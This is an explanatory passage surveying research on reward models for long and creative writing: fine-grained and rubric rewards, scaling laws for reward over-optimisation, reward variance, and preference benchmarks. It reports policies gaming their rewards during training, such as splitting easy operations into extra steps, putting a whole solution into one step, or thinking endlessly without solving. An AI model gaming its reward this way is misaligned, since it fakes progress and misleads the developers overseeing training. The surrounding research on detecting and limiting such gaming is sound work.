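The problem therefore matters most when answers are long, when good and bad passages occur independently, and when the developer can generate only a few samples. It doesn't arise in best-of-n, which chooses a whole answer and doesn't change the policy's weights. Some qualities also belong to the whole text. If the ending of a story makes sense of its opening, one score for the story may be the most accurate reward available. Whole-document rewards can work for very long texts too. *LongWriter-Zero* (2025) trained a model to write them using three such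 rewards, for length, format and writing quality. The writing quality reward came from a scalar reward model trained on preference pairs.

### Fine-Grained RLHF

Fine-Grained RLHF is the best-known early attempt to reward parts of an answer. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) tested it on two tasks.

In the simpler task, GPT-2 had to continue web text without becoming toxic. An existing toxicity detector supplied the reward. One method gave a single reward for the whole continuation, and the other gave a reward after each sentence, based on how much that sentence changed the toxicity. The sentence rewards add up to the single reward, apart from a constant, so the methods differed mainly in where in the text they assigned the reward. The researchers sampled four continuations of each prompt and recorded the highest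 toxicity among them. The average was 0.192 before training, 0.130 with a single reward and 0.081 with sentence rewards. Training with sentence rewards was also faster and produced more fluent text. The continuations were at most 48 tokens long, so the placement of rewards can matter even in short texts.

The second task was long-form question answering. The questions were ambiguous, such as who sang "I'm Coming Out", a Diana Ross song that others have covered. A model read some Wikipedia passages and wrote an answer. "Long-form" was relative, since the human-written reference answers averaged about 65 words. The researchers first trained a small model, T5-large, on 1,000 reference answers. Annotators then marked the errors in one model-written answer to each of 2,853 other training questions. Two annotators rarely agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, but they usually agreed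 on whether a larger unit contained one, so the researchers chose a different unit for each kind of error:

| Error | Unit scored | Agreement between annotators | Reward model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevance, repetition or incoherence | Part of a sentence | 83% | 69.6% |
| False or unverifiable facts | Sentence | 92% | 77.8% |
| Missing information | Whole answer | 85% | 70.9% (on pairs) |

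They trained a separate reward model for each kind of error. The first two gave +1 for a unit without an error and −1 for a unit with one, and PPO assigned this reward to the unit's last token. Missing information has no location, so the third model scored the whole answer, as an ordinary scalar reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss. They gave the three models weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3.

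For comparison, the same annotators ranked four answers to each question by overall quality, and the researchers trained a scalar reward model on the resulting 14,981 pairs. It predicted the preferred answer only 57.2% of the time. Marking errors and ranking answers each took about six minutes per question.

The researchers then had annotators evaluate answers to 200 test questions. Fine-grained training produced fewer factual errors and fewer irrelevant or repetitive passages than preference training. Compared with the model before reinforcement learning, preference training also reduced factual errors, but it made irrelevance and repetition worse. On completeness, the fine-grained answers won 19.5% of comparisons and lost 9.5%, with the rest tied. On overall quality, they won 30.5% and lost 24.5%, a difference of 61 wins to 49 that could easily be chance.

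This experiment can't show how much of the gain came from locating errors. The fine-grained system also separated the kinds of error, and its reward models were much more accurate than the preference model, which did little better than guessing. The toxicity experiment is better evidence about the effect of locating errors, because both versions used the same detector.

Wu and colleagues also found that the reward models competed with one another. Early in training, the relevance reward rose while the completeness reward fell, and later both trends reversed. The conflict is clearest when one model is removed:

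| Reward models used | Parts of sentences judged relevant | Sentences judged factual | Completeness score | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 52% | 83% | 0.27 | 102 |
| No relevance model | 25% | 77% | 0.74 | 179 |
| No factuality model | 72% | 64% | −0.18 | 78 |
| No completeness model | 57% | 80% | 0.12 | 94 |

Without the relevance model, the policy copied long stretches of the passages, which made its answers very complete but mostly irrelevant. Without the factuality model, it gave short answers and made up more information. Raising only the relevance weight, from 0.2 to 0.4, reduced the average answer length from 110 to 75.

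### Rewards for paragraphs and criteria

Recent methods often use an LLM judge instead of annotators, which makes it practical to score parts of much longer answers. In *Breaking the Long Horizon*, Xu, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained models to write research reports one paragraph at a time. The model writes eight versions of the next paragraph, all following the same text. A judge gives each version scores from 0 to 5 for how well it follows the outline, fits the preceding text and addresses the question. GRPO then compares the eight versions' average scores, so a good paragraph can't raise the score of a bad one elsewhere in the report.

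The researchers compared this with GRPO using one score for the entire report. They also tried giving each paragraph a single overall mark, which helps to separate the effect of scoring paragraphs from the effect of using three criteria. These are the results on DeepResearch Bench, a test of report writing scored out of 100:

| Model | Before training | One mark per report | One mark per paragraph | Three marks per paragraph |
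|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 29.49 | 33.42 | 34.55 | 35.61 |
| Qwen3-32B | 35.85 | 36.03 | 36.48 | 38.84 |
| Llama-3-8B | 26.09 | 27.60 | 29.55 | 31.16 |

Scoring paragraphs helped every model. It accounts for about half of the gain over a single score per report in the two smaller models, but only 0.45 of the 2.81-point gain in the largest. The rest of that gain came from asking the judge about three criteria instead of one. The same judge supplied the rewards and graded the results, but human annotators also preferred the reports from the full method. They gave it an average rank of 1.84 out of three, against 2.41 for training on whole-report scores and 2.72 for the untrained model.

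Smaller units weren't always better. Xu and colleagues varied the number of segments per report on Qwen3-8B and got scores of 34.26 with two segments, 36.95 with six, the best result, and 33.58 with ten. They suspect that very short segments make the whole report less coherent.

They also argue that one score per report has a structural flaw apart from noise, because rewards from other paragraphs interfere with each paragraph's update. To test this, they gave every paragraph the report's total score as its reward and used larger groups to reduce the noise. This version scored 34.16, below the full method's 35.61. But larger groups don't eliminate noise, so it may also explain the remaining gap. By the earlier policy-gradient argument, the interference from earlier paragraphs averages to zero, and the part from later paragraphs is partly deserved credit. Without that part, a paragraph gets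 no reward for setting up a later one. The coherence mark depends only on the preceding text, so in a mystery story it wouldn't reward a clue for its use in a later chapter.

Another approach still judges the whole answer but changes how the credit is spread. In *CoCA* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a judge decides whether each answer meets each criterion in a rubric. Suppose an answer does better than its group on one criterion, which is worth +0.2, and worse on another, which is worth −0.2. Standard GRPO adds these to get zero, so the policy learns nothing from the answer, as with reports B and C. CoCA keeps the two credits separate and applies each to the tokens most relevant to its criterion. It finds those tokens by showing the policy the criterion and measuring how much the policy's predictions change at each point in the answer. A related method, *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026), trains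 a separate model to find the relevant tokens.

Such conflicts were common. In 54.6% of the medical answers and 50.4% of the science answers sampled during training, at least one criterion's credit had the opposite sign to the answer's overall advantage. CoCA raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average score on seven medical and scientific benchmarks from 55.3% to 64.5%, compared with 60.3% for standard rubric training.

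Zhu and colleagues also shuffled CoCA's token weights at random within each answer. The average fell to 53.1%, lower than before training. Since the shuffle was random, each token should still have received the same credit on average as in standard training, so the extra noise alone seems to have ruined the result. This weakens the reply that errors average out, because real training runs are finite and may go wrong before the errors cancel.

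### The costs of denser rewards

Someone or something has to judge all the extra parts. Fine-grained feedback cost Wu and colleagues no more than comparisons, but the answers in their study were short, and a 3,000-word report has many more claims to check. In mathematics, the most widely used set of human step labels contains 800,000 labels but covers only 12,000 problems, according to *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025).

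Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, reduced this cost for factual claims. They used a large model with web search to check claims in long answers, then trained small classifiers to predict its verdicts from the internal activations of Gemma 3 12B. Some classifiers find doubtful claims, which the policy then keeps, retracts or corrects, and others reward good retractions and corrections. This was about 90 times cheaper per rewarded correction than using the large model. The complete system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model, but only 10 of those 58 points came from the policy making fewer errors to begin with. Another 35 came from inserting corrections into the answer as the policy wrote it, which made later errors less likely, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. Most of the benefit therefore depends on running the classifiers whenever the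 model is used.

Denser rewards also give the policy more ways to raise its score without improving its work. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that if a model for scoring steps rewards plausible steps instead of valid ones, the policy may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable. Rahman and colleagues trained a model on mathematics and saw it manipulate the number of steps. One of their rewards gave 40% of the weight to the share of steps judged correct and 60% to the verdict on the whole solution. A solution with three correct steps out of four gets 0.30 for its steps. The policy learned to split easy operations into extra steps, and adding eight correct ones this way raises the 0.30 to 0.37 without fixing the mistake. Under another reward, which divided the credit by the number of steps, it learned to put its whole solution into a single step.

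The reward that mixed in the share of correct steps gave the worst results of the four tested. A reward based only on the final verdict of a judge that had checked every step gave an average accuracy of 41.1% on three mathematics tests. The best step-level method reached 44.0% by cancelling updates that would have reinforced a wrong step or discouraged a correct one. It too needed a penalty to stop the policy from adding steps.

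How step rewards are combined makes a large difference. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) found in *Stop Summation* that adding them up made training collapse almost immediately. Their reward model scored steps highly when the policy was thinking about the problem, so the policy learned to keep thinking without ever solving it. When they based the reward on the lowest-scoring step instead, extra good steps no longer raised it. Training then matched the results of training with final-answer checks, in about 30% as many training steps.

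In mathematics, a wrong final answer exposes these tricks. A model rewarded for each acceptable paragraph of a report could add safe, empty ones, and there would be no answer key to reveal the padding. Scoring an answer by its worst paragraph would discourage padding, but it would also discourage risks, since a story with nine brilliant scenes and one failed experiment would score below a story that was competent throughout.

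## Telling excellent answers from good ones

Scoring paragraphs instead of whole reports doesn't help much if the reward model gives a competent paragraph and a superb one the same score. This weakness matters most late in training, once the policy has stopped writing bad answers. The argument that it is the reward model's decisive weakness starts from an older finding about the effects of over-optimizing a score.

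### Measuring over-optimisation

Stiennon and colleagues saw reward over-optimisation in their summaries, but human labels cost too much to trace it in detail. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human labellers with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. They called it the gold model and treated its scores as the true reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90,000 to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using best-of-n or PPO, and tracked the gold score.

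The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Two formulas fit the gold curves well. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in gold score is:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how fast the damage grows. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the best-of-n gain peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. At d = 5 the gain is back to zero. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

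With larger proxies, the gold score peaked higher and later, and the coefficients changed smoothly with size. More data helped too, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Using four times as much data clearly helped, but going over the same data four times made no difference. A larger policy gained less because it started from a higher score, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early and didn't raise the gold score available at a given KL divergence, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings.

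The gold model stands in for people. The experiment measures how far a proxy departs from the gold model's labels, but it does not measure any gap between those labels and what people want.

### Why quality can fall while the score rises

Simple random error can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves with the same variance. Then raising the proxy score by 2 points raises the true reward by 1 point on average. In general, the true reward rises by the fraction

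Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise))

of the rise in the proxy. It lags behind but never declines. Gao and colleagues therefore blame the decline mainly on answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy learns to reward length, and the policy goes on lengthening its answers after the extra text has stopped helping.

Rare, enormous errors would be another cause. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies errors with a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Suppose the chance that the reward model overrates an answer by more than t points is 1/t³. Only one answer in a billion is then overrated by more than 1,000 points. A policy that writes such answers 1% of the time raises its average score by about 15 points, with a KL divergence of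 only 0.15 nats (the unit of KL divergence under natural logarithms). It can gain the same 15 points with a KL divergence of only 0.0003 nats if one in every 100,000 of its answers is overrated by more than a million points. The rest of its answers stay the same, so the average score rises sharply while quality hardly changes and the KL penalty stays very small.

Kwa and colleagues tested whether the scores from two open reward models have heavy tails. They scored random text and ordinary chatbot answers, and searched for text that one of the models overrated. The scores looked light-tailed, although one test on random text was ambiguous. The overrated text they found was all very improbable. Writing the best example 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by a few hundredths of a point.

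This leaves a puzzle, because they also prove that light-tailed errors do no such harm if they are independent of quality. In that case, weakening the KL penalty can raise true quality without limit, provided that quality has no ceiling. They suspect that the errors behind the gold curves do depend on quality. In their example of such errors, true quality follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The reward model scores answers exactly unless their quality is between −1 and 1, in which case it adds a random error with a standard deviation of 2. The error averages zero at every level of quality, so the reward model is unbiased. Yet among answers scoring above 4, these middling ones outnumber those whose true quality is above 4 by more than 500 to one, and a higher cut-off makes the ratio worse.

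### Over-optimisation since 2022

The finding has held up with newer models. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They wanted to know how the amount of data limits the best gold score that optimisation can reach. In their model, the true rewards of the possible answers are independent draws from a bell curve, and comparisons are the only evidence about them. They prove that

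gain ≤ σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where M is the number of comparisons, K the KL divergence allowed, σ the standard deviation of the true reward, and p the fraction of all answers that suit a given prompt. Once K passes the logarithm, moving the policy further can't raise the limit, because the data doesn't show which answers are better still.

The measured peaks closely followed the predicted square root of log M. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted about as well, and both fitted far better than M or its square root. If the gain is proportional to √(log M), going from 1,000 comparisons to a million increases it by only 41%, so further progress at the top requires many more comparisons. Aouad and colleagues tested this by selecting or reweighting answers that a fixed policy had already written. Only 6.8% of the training prompts asked for creative writing.

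Over-optimisation can occur without a separate reward model. *Direct alignment* methods train the policy directly on preference pairs, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fits these methods' results when GPT-4 judges quality. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes over-optimisation as familiar from practical training runs, where the reward keeps climbing while other evaluations peak and then decline.

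The pattern isn't inevitable, however. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount never changes which answer best-of-n picks. The harm depends on whether the errors favour the answers that optimisation selects. General caution about the reward model doesn't guarantee an improvement either. A standard method designed for the worst plausible reward reached a lower peak than plain PPO in the experiments of *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026).

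### Which ranking errors do the damage

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, locate the harmful errors at the top of the range. They start from the exact solution to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty:

π(y|x) ∝ π_start(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β)

Here β is the weight of the penalty, as in Stiennon and colleagues' reward, so training optimises the reward more strongly when β is smaller. If one answer scores 0.1 more than another, training multiplies its probability relative to the other by 1.65 when β is 0.2, and by 148 when β is 0.02.

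Their theorem makes two assumptions. The true reward of the starting policy's answers is spread evenly between 0 and 1, which amounts to measuring quality by percentile: an answer at 0.9 beats 90% of what the policy wrote before training. And the proxy only reorders the answers. It replaces each true reward r* with f(r*), and the resulting scores are also spread evenly between 0 and 1. The expected true reward after training is then

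∫₀¹ f⁻¹(u) e^(u/β) du / (β(e^(1/β) − 1))

where f⁻¹(u) is the true reward of an answer that the proxy scores u. Training reweights answers by their proxy scores alone, and those scores have the same distribution for every f. So every such proxy moves the policy equally far from its starting point, and only the quality of the answers it arrives at differs. Since e^(u/β) is largest when u is near 1, errors among the answers with the highest proxy scores count most.

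The effect is easy to see in numbers. Before training, the expected true reward is 0.5. Afterwards it is:

| Proxy | β = 0.2 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| Bottom half ranked backwards | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| Top half ranked backwards | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Top tenth ranked backwards | 0.80 | 0.92 |

The KL divergence is 0.65 nats in the first column and 2.91 in the second, whichever proxy is used. At β = 0.2, 92% of the trained policy's answers already come from the half that the proxy ranks higher, so errors in the lower half have little effect. Harder optimisation removes that remaining effect but makes the top-half error more harmful, because the policy concentrates on the answer the proxy ranks highest, which is only average. Quality rises from 0.5 to about 0.63 and then falls back, much like the gold curves.

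The last row is some reason not to overstate the problem. If the proxy reverses only the top tenth, the answer it ranks first still beats 90% of the original ones, so the loss can't exceed 0.1. Whether that loss is small depends on the task, because percentiles don't measure how much better one answer is than another. For a short story, the step from the 90th percentile to the 99th may be the one readers care about.

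The theorem also assumes that equally good answers get equal scores, so it doesn't apply to a proxy that prefers a long answer to an equally good short one. Gao and colleagues used this kind of error to explain the decline.

### Rubrics that separate strong answers

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea in training with rubrics designed to tell strong answers apart. GPT-4.1 drafted a rubric for each prompt, then compared two answers and added criteria that distinguished them. On one medical question, two answers tied at 18 points out of 20 until GPT-4.1 added criteria, including whether the answer called for urgent imaging. The "good" answers came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the "great" ones from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The most diverse version drew on answers from 16 leading models.

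The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO on each type of rubric. GPT-4.1 then compared its answers with those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model. Their main results include no scalar reward model, but an appendix reports three for the health prompts. These are the percentages of comparisons won, along with the score on HealthBench, a medical benchmark that uses experts' rubrics:

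| Reward | General | Finance | Health | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-draft rubric | 31.3 | 37.2 | 21.7 | 0.300 |
| Rubric revised with one good pair | 33.5 | 39.1 | 22.4 | 0.291 |
| Rubric revised with one great pair | 36.8 | 42.2 | 26.5 | 0.316 |
| Rubric revised with four great pairs | 38.7 | 48.9 | 31.4 | 0.335 |
| Rubric revised with four great, diverse pairs | 39.7 | 49.6 | 34.4 | 0.351 |
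| Scalar model, pairs from the starting policy | – | – | 26.8 | 0.304 |
| Scalar model, great pairs | – | – | 22.4 | 0.280 |
| Scalar model, both kinds of pair | – | – | 30.7 | 0.303 |

Rubrics were better when they were based on better answers. In longer runs, policies trained on the first-draft rubric, or on one revised with a single pair of answers, peaked early and then declined quickly, while policies trained on a rubric revised with diverse pairs didn't decline until late in training.

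The comparison with scalar models is less clear. The scalar model trained on the policy's own answers won more often than the first-draft rubric and about as often as the rubric from one great pair. The best rubric beat the best scalar model by 3.7 points, and by more on HealthBench, but the scalar models were at a disadvantage. They were trained on about 5,000 pairs of each kind, with ten passes over the data instead of the usual one. They were also built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, while GPT-4.1-mini checked the rubrics. HealthBench also grades by rubric, which may favour a policy trained on rubrics.

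Zhang and colleagues also measured how often the rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1 on which of two answers was better. For pairs written by the stronger Qwen3-8B, agreement rose from 40.3% with the first draft to 49.2% with four great pairs. For pairs written by the base model, it rose from 66.2% to 68.9%. Ties counted as errors, which lowers all these figures, but even the best rubric identified the better of two strong answers only about half the time. The researchers give no such figures for their scalar models, so the experiment doesn't show that those models were worse at comparing strong answers. It is also a poor guide to creative work, because the researchers excluded creative writing and other open-ended requests when they hand-picked their general prompts.

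### When good answers get nearly equal scores

A reward model that ranks every answer correctly can still make training very slow. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trace this to reward variance, which measures how widely the scores of the policy's own answers are spread:

Var = E[(r(x, y) − mean)²]

Reward variance measures how much scores differ among the answers a policy writes to the same prompt. It equals half the average squared gap between the scores of two independently sampled answers. It is low if all the likely answers score about the same, even if some very unlikely answer scores far higher.

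The simplest kind of policy shows why this matters. Suppose it stores one adjustable number for each possible answer and converts these numbers into probabilities. Policy gradient training changes the number for answer y at the rate

π(y|x) · (r(x, y) − mean)

Training barely changes the policy when the likely answers all score close to the mean, because each contributes little to the update. A superb answer may score far above the mean, but if the policy writes it only once in a million attempts, it also contributes little on average.

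For language models in general, Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to

(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 multiplies this minimum time by ten. The bound applies to the true reward as well as the proxy. The proof also shows that low variance keeps the gradient from growing quickly, since a small gradient at the start wouldn't be enough to establish the bound. The proof assumes exact gradients and very small steps, while real training estimates the gradient from a few sampled answers.

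They then prove, for the simplest kind of policy, that an accurate reward model does not guarantee fast training. Training with a perfectly accurate model can take arbitrarily long if the model ranks the likely answers correctly but gives them nearly equal scores. It can be fast with a model that gets almost every pair wrong, if that model scores one excellent answer far above everything else. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate model is always the best choice for it.

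Reward variance also depends on the policy, so a reward model that works well for one policy can fail for another, or for the same policy once it improves. A reward model may separate bad answers from decent ones but give decent and excellent answers similar scores. Its scores vary widely while the policy writes both bad and decent answers. Once the bad answers disappear, the variance shrinks and progress from decent to excellent answers slows.

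The researchers used ArmoRM, a reward model with 19 attributes, as the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from other models. These five were 59% to 66% accurate on the policy's own answers. A sixth ranked every pair as ArmoRM did, but its rewards had low variance. The researchers used each of the six to train Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with a policy gradient method called RLOO. Unlike GRPO, RLOO doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards.

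The perfectly accurate model with low variance raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate ones. Early on, one of the imperfect models even did better than training on ArmoRM's own scores, though with longer training the gains from imperfect models levelled off sooner and could reverse. Across these reward models, the gain in true reward after one epoch had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.40 with accuracy. The average of the two had the highest correlation, at 0.94. With the smaller Pythia-1B, the correlation for variance alone was only 0.41, but the average still reached 0.89. High variance alone is not enough. In a separate test of four public reward models, training on the one with the highest variance raised that model's own score most for every policy, but the model was too inaccurate for the true reward to rise correspondingly.

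The researchers made the sixth reward model by multiplying ArmoRM's scores by 0.001 on half of the prompts. The policy therefore received almost no signal on those prompts and a normal signal on the rest. This is a fair test of the theorem, but it doesn't show that ordinary reward models give their best answers nearly equal scores.

### What GRPO's division changes

GRPO would undo this shrinking of the scores, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels any rescaling of a prompt's scores. In a group of two answers, the better one gets +1 and the worse one −1 however close their scores are, unless they tie. Razin and colleagues sampled two answers per prompt, but they used GRPO only to repeat their comparison of different policies, not in the test with the shrunken scores. Their bound on training time also doesn't directly apply to GRPO, because it assumes that training follows the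 gradient of the expected reward without rescaling each prompt's scores.

Dividing the advantages by the standard deviation of the scores restores only the size of the updates. Suppose that a reward model's score is the true quality of an answer plus an error with a standard deviation of 0.3. Early in training, true quality has a standard deviation of 1, and its correlation with the scores is 0.96. Later, the policy's answers are all good, the standard deviation of their true quality is only 0.1, and the correlation falls to 0.32. Without the division, the advantages would be about 3.3 times smaller, so the policy would change more slowly. With it, the advantages stay the same size but mostly reflect errors.

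Razin and colleagues similarly note that scaling rewards up also amplifies noise in the gradient estimates, and in preliminary tests it didn't change the trends they had found. Sampling more answers reduces this noise but doesn't correct a scalar reward model's own errors, because the model gives the same text the same wrong score every time. If those errors follow a pattern, such as higher scores for longer endings, the policy can learn it. Under GRPO, poor separation among the best answers is therefore more likely to lead to over-optimisation than to stall training.

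### Rubric rewards have the same weakness

Both theorems apply whatever the source of the reward, including a rubric. A rubric that gives every competent report 18 points out of 20 has no variance on those reports, and one that rewards the wrong features at the top of the scale trains the policy in the wrong direction, just as a scalar model would.

Rubrics are easy to over-optimise. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini checking the criteria. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the model's answers to a separate set of medical prompts. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's climbed to 72%. In a similar experiment on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak. Removing a random 30% to 50%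 of the criteria at each step, so that no single criterion was a constant target, reduced this fall to between 16 and 18 points.

Having a reward model reason in writing before it gives a verdict doesn't remove the problem either. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes work on generative reward models in which this reasoning improved accuracy on test data, but the advantage shrank, and often reversed, when the models were used to train a policy.

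The case against scalar reward models therefore depends on the further claim that they rank strong answers less accurately than the alternatives do. The scarcity of excellent answers in preference data is some reason to expect this, but the results on over-optimisation and reward variance don't establish it. A direct test would give scalar models and other judges the same pairs of strong answers and check their choices against those of skilled readers.

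## How accurate scalar reward models are on long and creative writing

Researchers usually test a reward model by giving it pairs of answers with a known winner and counting how often it scores the winner higher. Random guessing gets 50%. Few benchmarks of this kind include long texts or creative writing, and those that do seem to contradict one another. In one, scalar models barely beat guessing. In another, they beat every chatbot tested as a judge, and in a third, a small scalar model ranks first.

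### What the general benchmarks contain

*RewardBench* (2024) established the format for these tests, using pairs of answers to prompts on chat, reasoning and safety. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a harder successor, *RewardBench 2*, from new human prompts, and models score about 20 points lower on it. Part of that drop comes from a change in format. Most of the 1,865 cases set one chosen answer against three rejected ones (*Beyond Rubrics*, 2026), so guessing gets only 25% on them.

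RewardBench 2 has six subsets, which cover factuality, focus, mathematics, precise instructions, safety and ties. None is about writing. The answers are also short. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) measured an average of 195 tokens (roughly 150 words) in RewardBench and 312 tokens (roughly 230 words) in RewardBench 2. A high score on either benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a reward model can judge a short story, and weaker still that it can judge a 3,000-word report.

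### Creative writing with the errors removed

*Beyond Correctness* (2026) introduced WritingPreferenceBench, a benchmark meant to test taste separately from correctness. Twenty language models wrote answers to prompts in eight genres, from poetry and fiction to advertising copy and business documents. An automatic filter discarded about 15% of the answers for bad grammar, factual errors or ignoring the prompt. Eleven trained annotators graded the rest from 0 to 3, where 3 meant good enough to publish, 2 competent but predictable, and 1 formulaic. A pair of answers entered the benchmark if at least two of three annotators agreed on which was better, the scores differed by at least one point, and the lengths weren't too far apart. This left 1,200 English pairs and 600 Chinese ones.

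The paper reports 52.7% accuracy for scalar reward models, 53.9% for general chatbots prompted as judges, and 81.8% for generative reward models that write out their reasoning first. It suggests that judging creative quality may require such reasoning. But the first two figures are averages over several models, while 81.8% is the best score of one model in one language:

| Reward model | Kind | English | Chinese |
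|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Mistral-7B | Scalar | 62.6 | 55.6 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 53.1 | 52.0 |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | Scalar | 46.8 | 51.2 |
| AceMath-7B | Scalar | 46.8 | 53.5 |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Generative | 81.8 | 73.3 |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Generative | 62.5 | 62.6 |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Generative | 56.8 | 50.3 |

The generative models averaged 67% in English and 62% in Chinese, against 52% and 53% for the scalar ones. Removing one model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, lowers the generative average in English to just under 60%, below the best scalar model's score. Written reasoning can't fully explain the generative models' advantage, because RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B, a model of the same family and about the same size, also reasons before it chooses but scored 25 points lower. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*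 (2026) reports only 44.7% for another reasoning judge, RRM-7B, apparently on the Chinese pairs.

The scalar average also has problems. It includes AceMath-7B, a grader for mathematics, whose poetry scores are weak evidence about scalar models in general. AceMath-7B's English results also match those of Skywork-Gemma-2-27B exactly in seven of the eight genres and differ by one point in the eighth. Two unrelated models are unlikely to agree that closely, so one of the rows is probably a copying error. With 1,200 pairs, a model that guesses should score within about three points of 50%. RM-Mistral-7B scored 62.6%, far outside that range, and beat 12 of the 14 chatbots in English.

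The paper calls the scalar models' failures in some genres catastrophic. In its most striking example, AceMath-7B scored 18.2% on Chinese poetry. Nearly all the Chinese poetry scores are multiples of one-eleventh, which suggests that the genre has 11 pairs and that AceMath-7B got two right. The length check was also loose, since winning English texts averaged 1,450 words and losing ones 840, although the medians were closer, at about 960 and 790.

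The evidence still supports a narrower finding, that some widely used scalar models do little better than guessing on creative writing without obvious errors. The cause is less clear. The researchers attribute the drop from 95% on RewardBench to the absence of such errors, but the two benchmarks also differ in task, length and labelers. Testing the same stories with and without errors would isolate their effect.

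### Stories that readers voted for

None of the scalar models in that comparison had been trained specifically on creative writing. In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) trained scalar models on stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post stories in response to prompts and readers vote on them. Each pair in their data consists of two human-written stories for the same prompt, and the one with more upvotes counts as the winner.

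Votes reflect exposure as well as quality, so the researchers filtered the pairs. They dropped stories with fewer than 10 upvotes and pairs whose totals differed by less than 25%. They required the winner to be the later of the two posts, so that it couldn't have won just by being visible for longer. They also removed pairs until longer stories won no more often than shorter ones. This left 43,827 training pairs from before 2023 and 2,480 test pairs from 2023 onwards, with test stories averaging 550 words.

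| Judge | Agreement with the votes |
|---|---|
| Scalar model, trained on LitBench | 78% |
| Generative model, trained to give only a verdict | 78% |
| Generative model, trained to reason first | 72% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, prompted | 73% |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 70% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, prompted | 58% |

The best scalar model started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama. A Llama of that size reached only 58% with prompting alone, so training on similar stories added about 20 points, enough to beat the commercial chatbots.

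Whether written reasoning makes a judge less accurate seems to depend on how the judge learned to reason. Fein and colleagues trained their model to imitate explanations by GPT-4.1. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) used the LitBench stories to compare imitation with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts. A 4-billion-parameter judge scored 60.0% before training, 64.7% after imitating a larger model's reasoning, and 83.2% after reinforcement learning. At every size tested, judges that learned to reason through reinforcement learning were more accurate than judges trained to give only a verdict. The 83.2% isn't comparable with LitBench's 78% because the labels came from a 32-billion-parameter model, which agreed with the Reddit votes 79% of the time. *UniCreative* (2026) reports 80.7% for a generative judge, alongside the earlier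 figures of about 78% for scalar models and 73% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Fein and colleagues also tested whether their filtering mattered, using scalar models with 1 billion parameters. A model trained on 395,000 pairs chosen by vote counts alone levelled off at 65% accuracy. Another, trained on 1.03 million pairs that also met the rule about posting times but had no correction for length, levelled off at 70% and strongly tended to score the longer story higher. The filtered set gave better results than either with a small fraction of the pairs, but the comparison somewhat favours it because the researchers applied the same filters to the test set.

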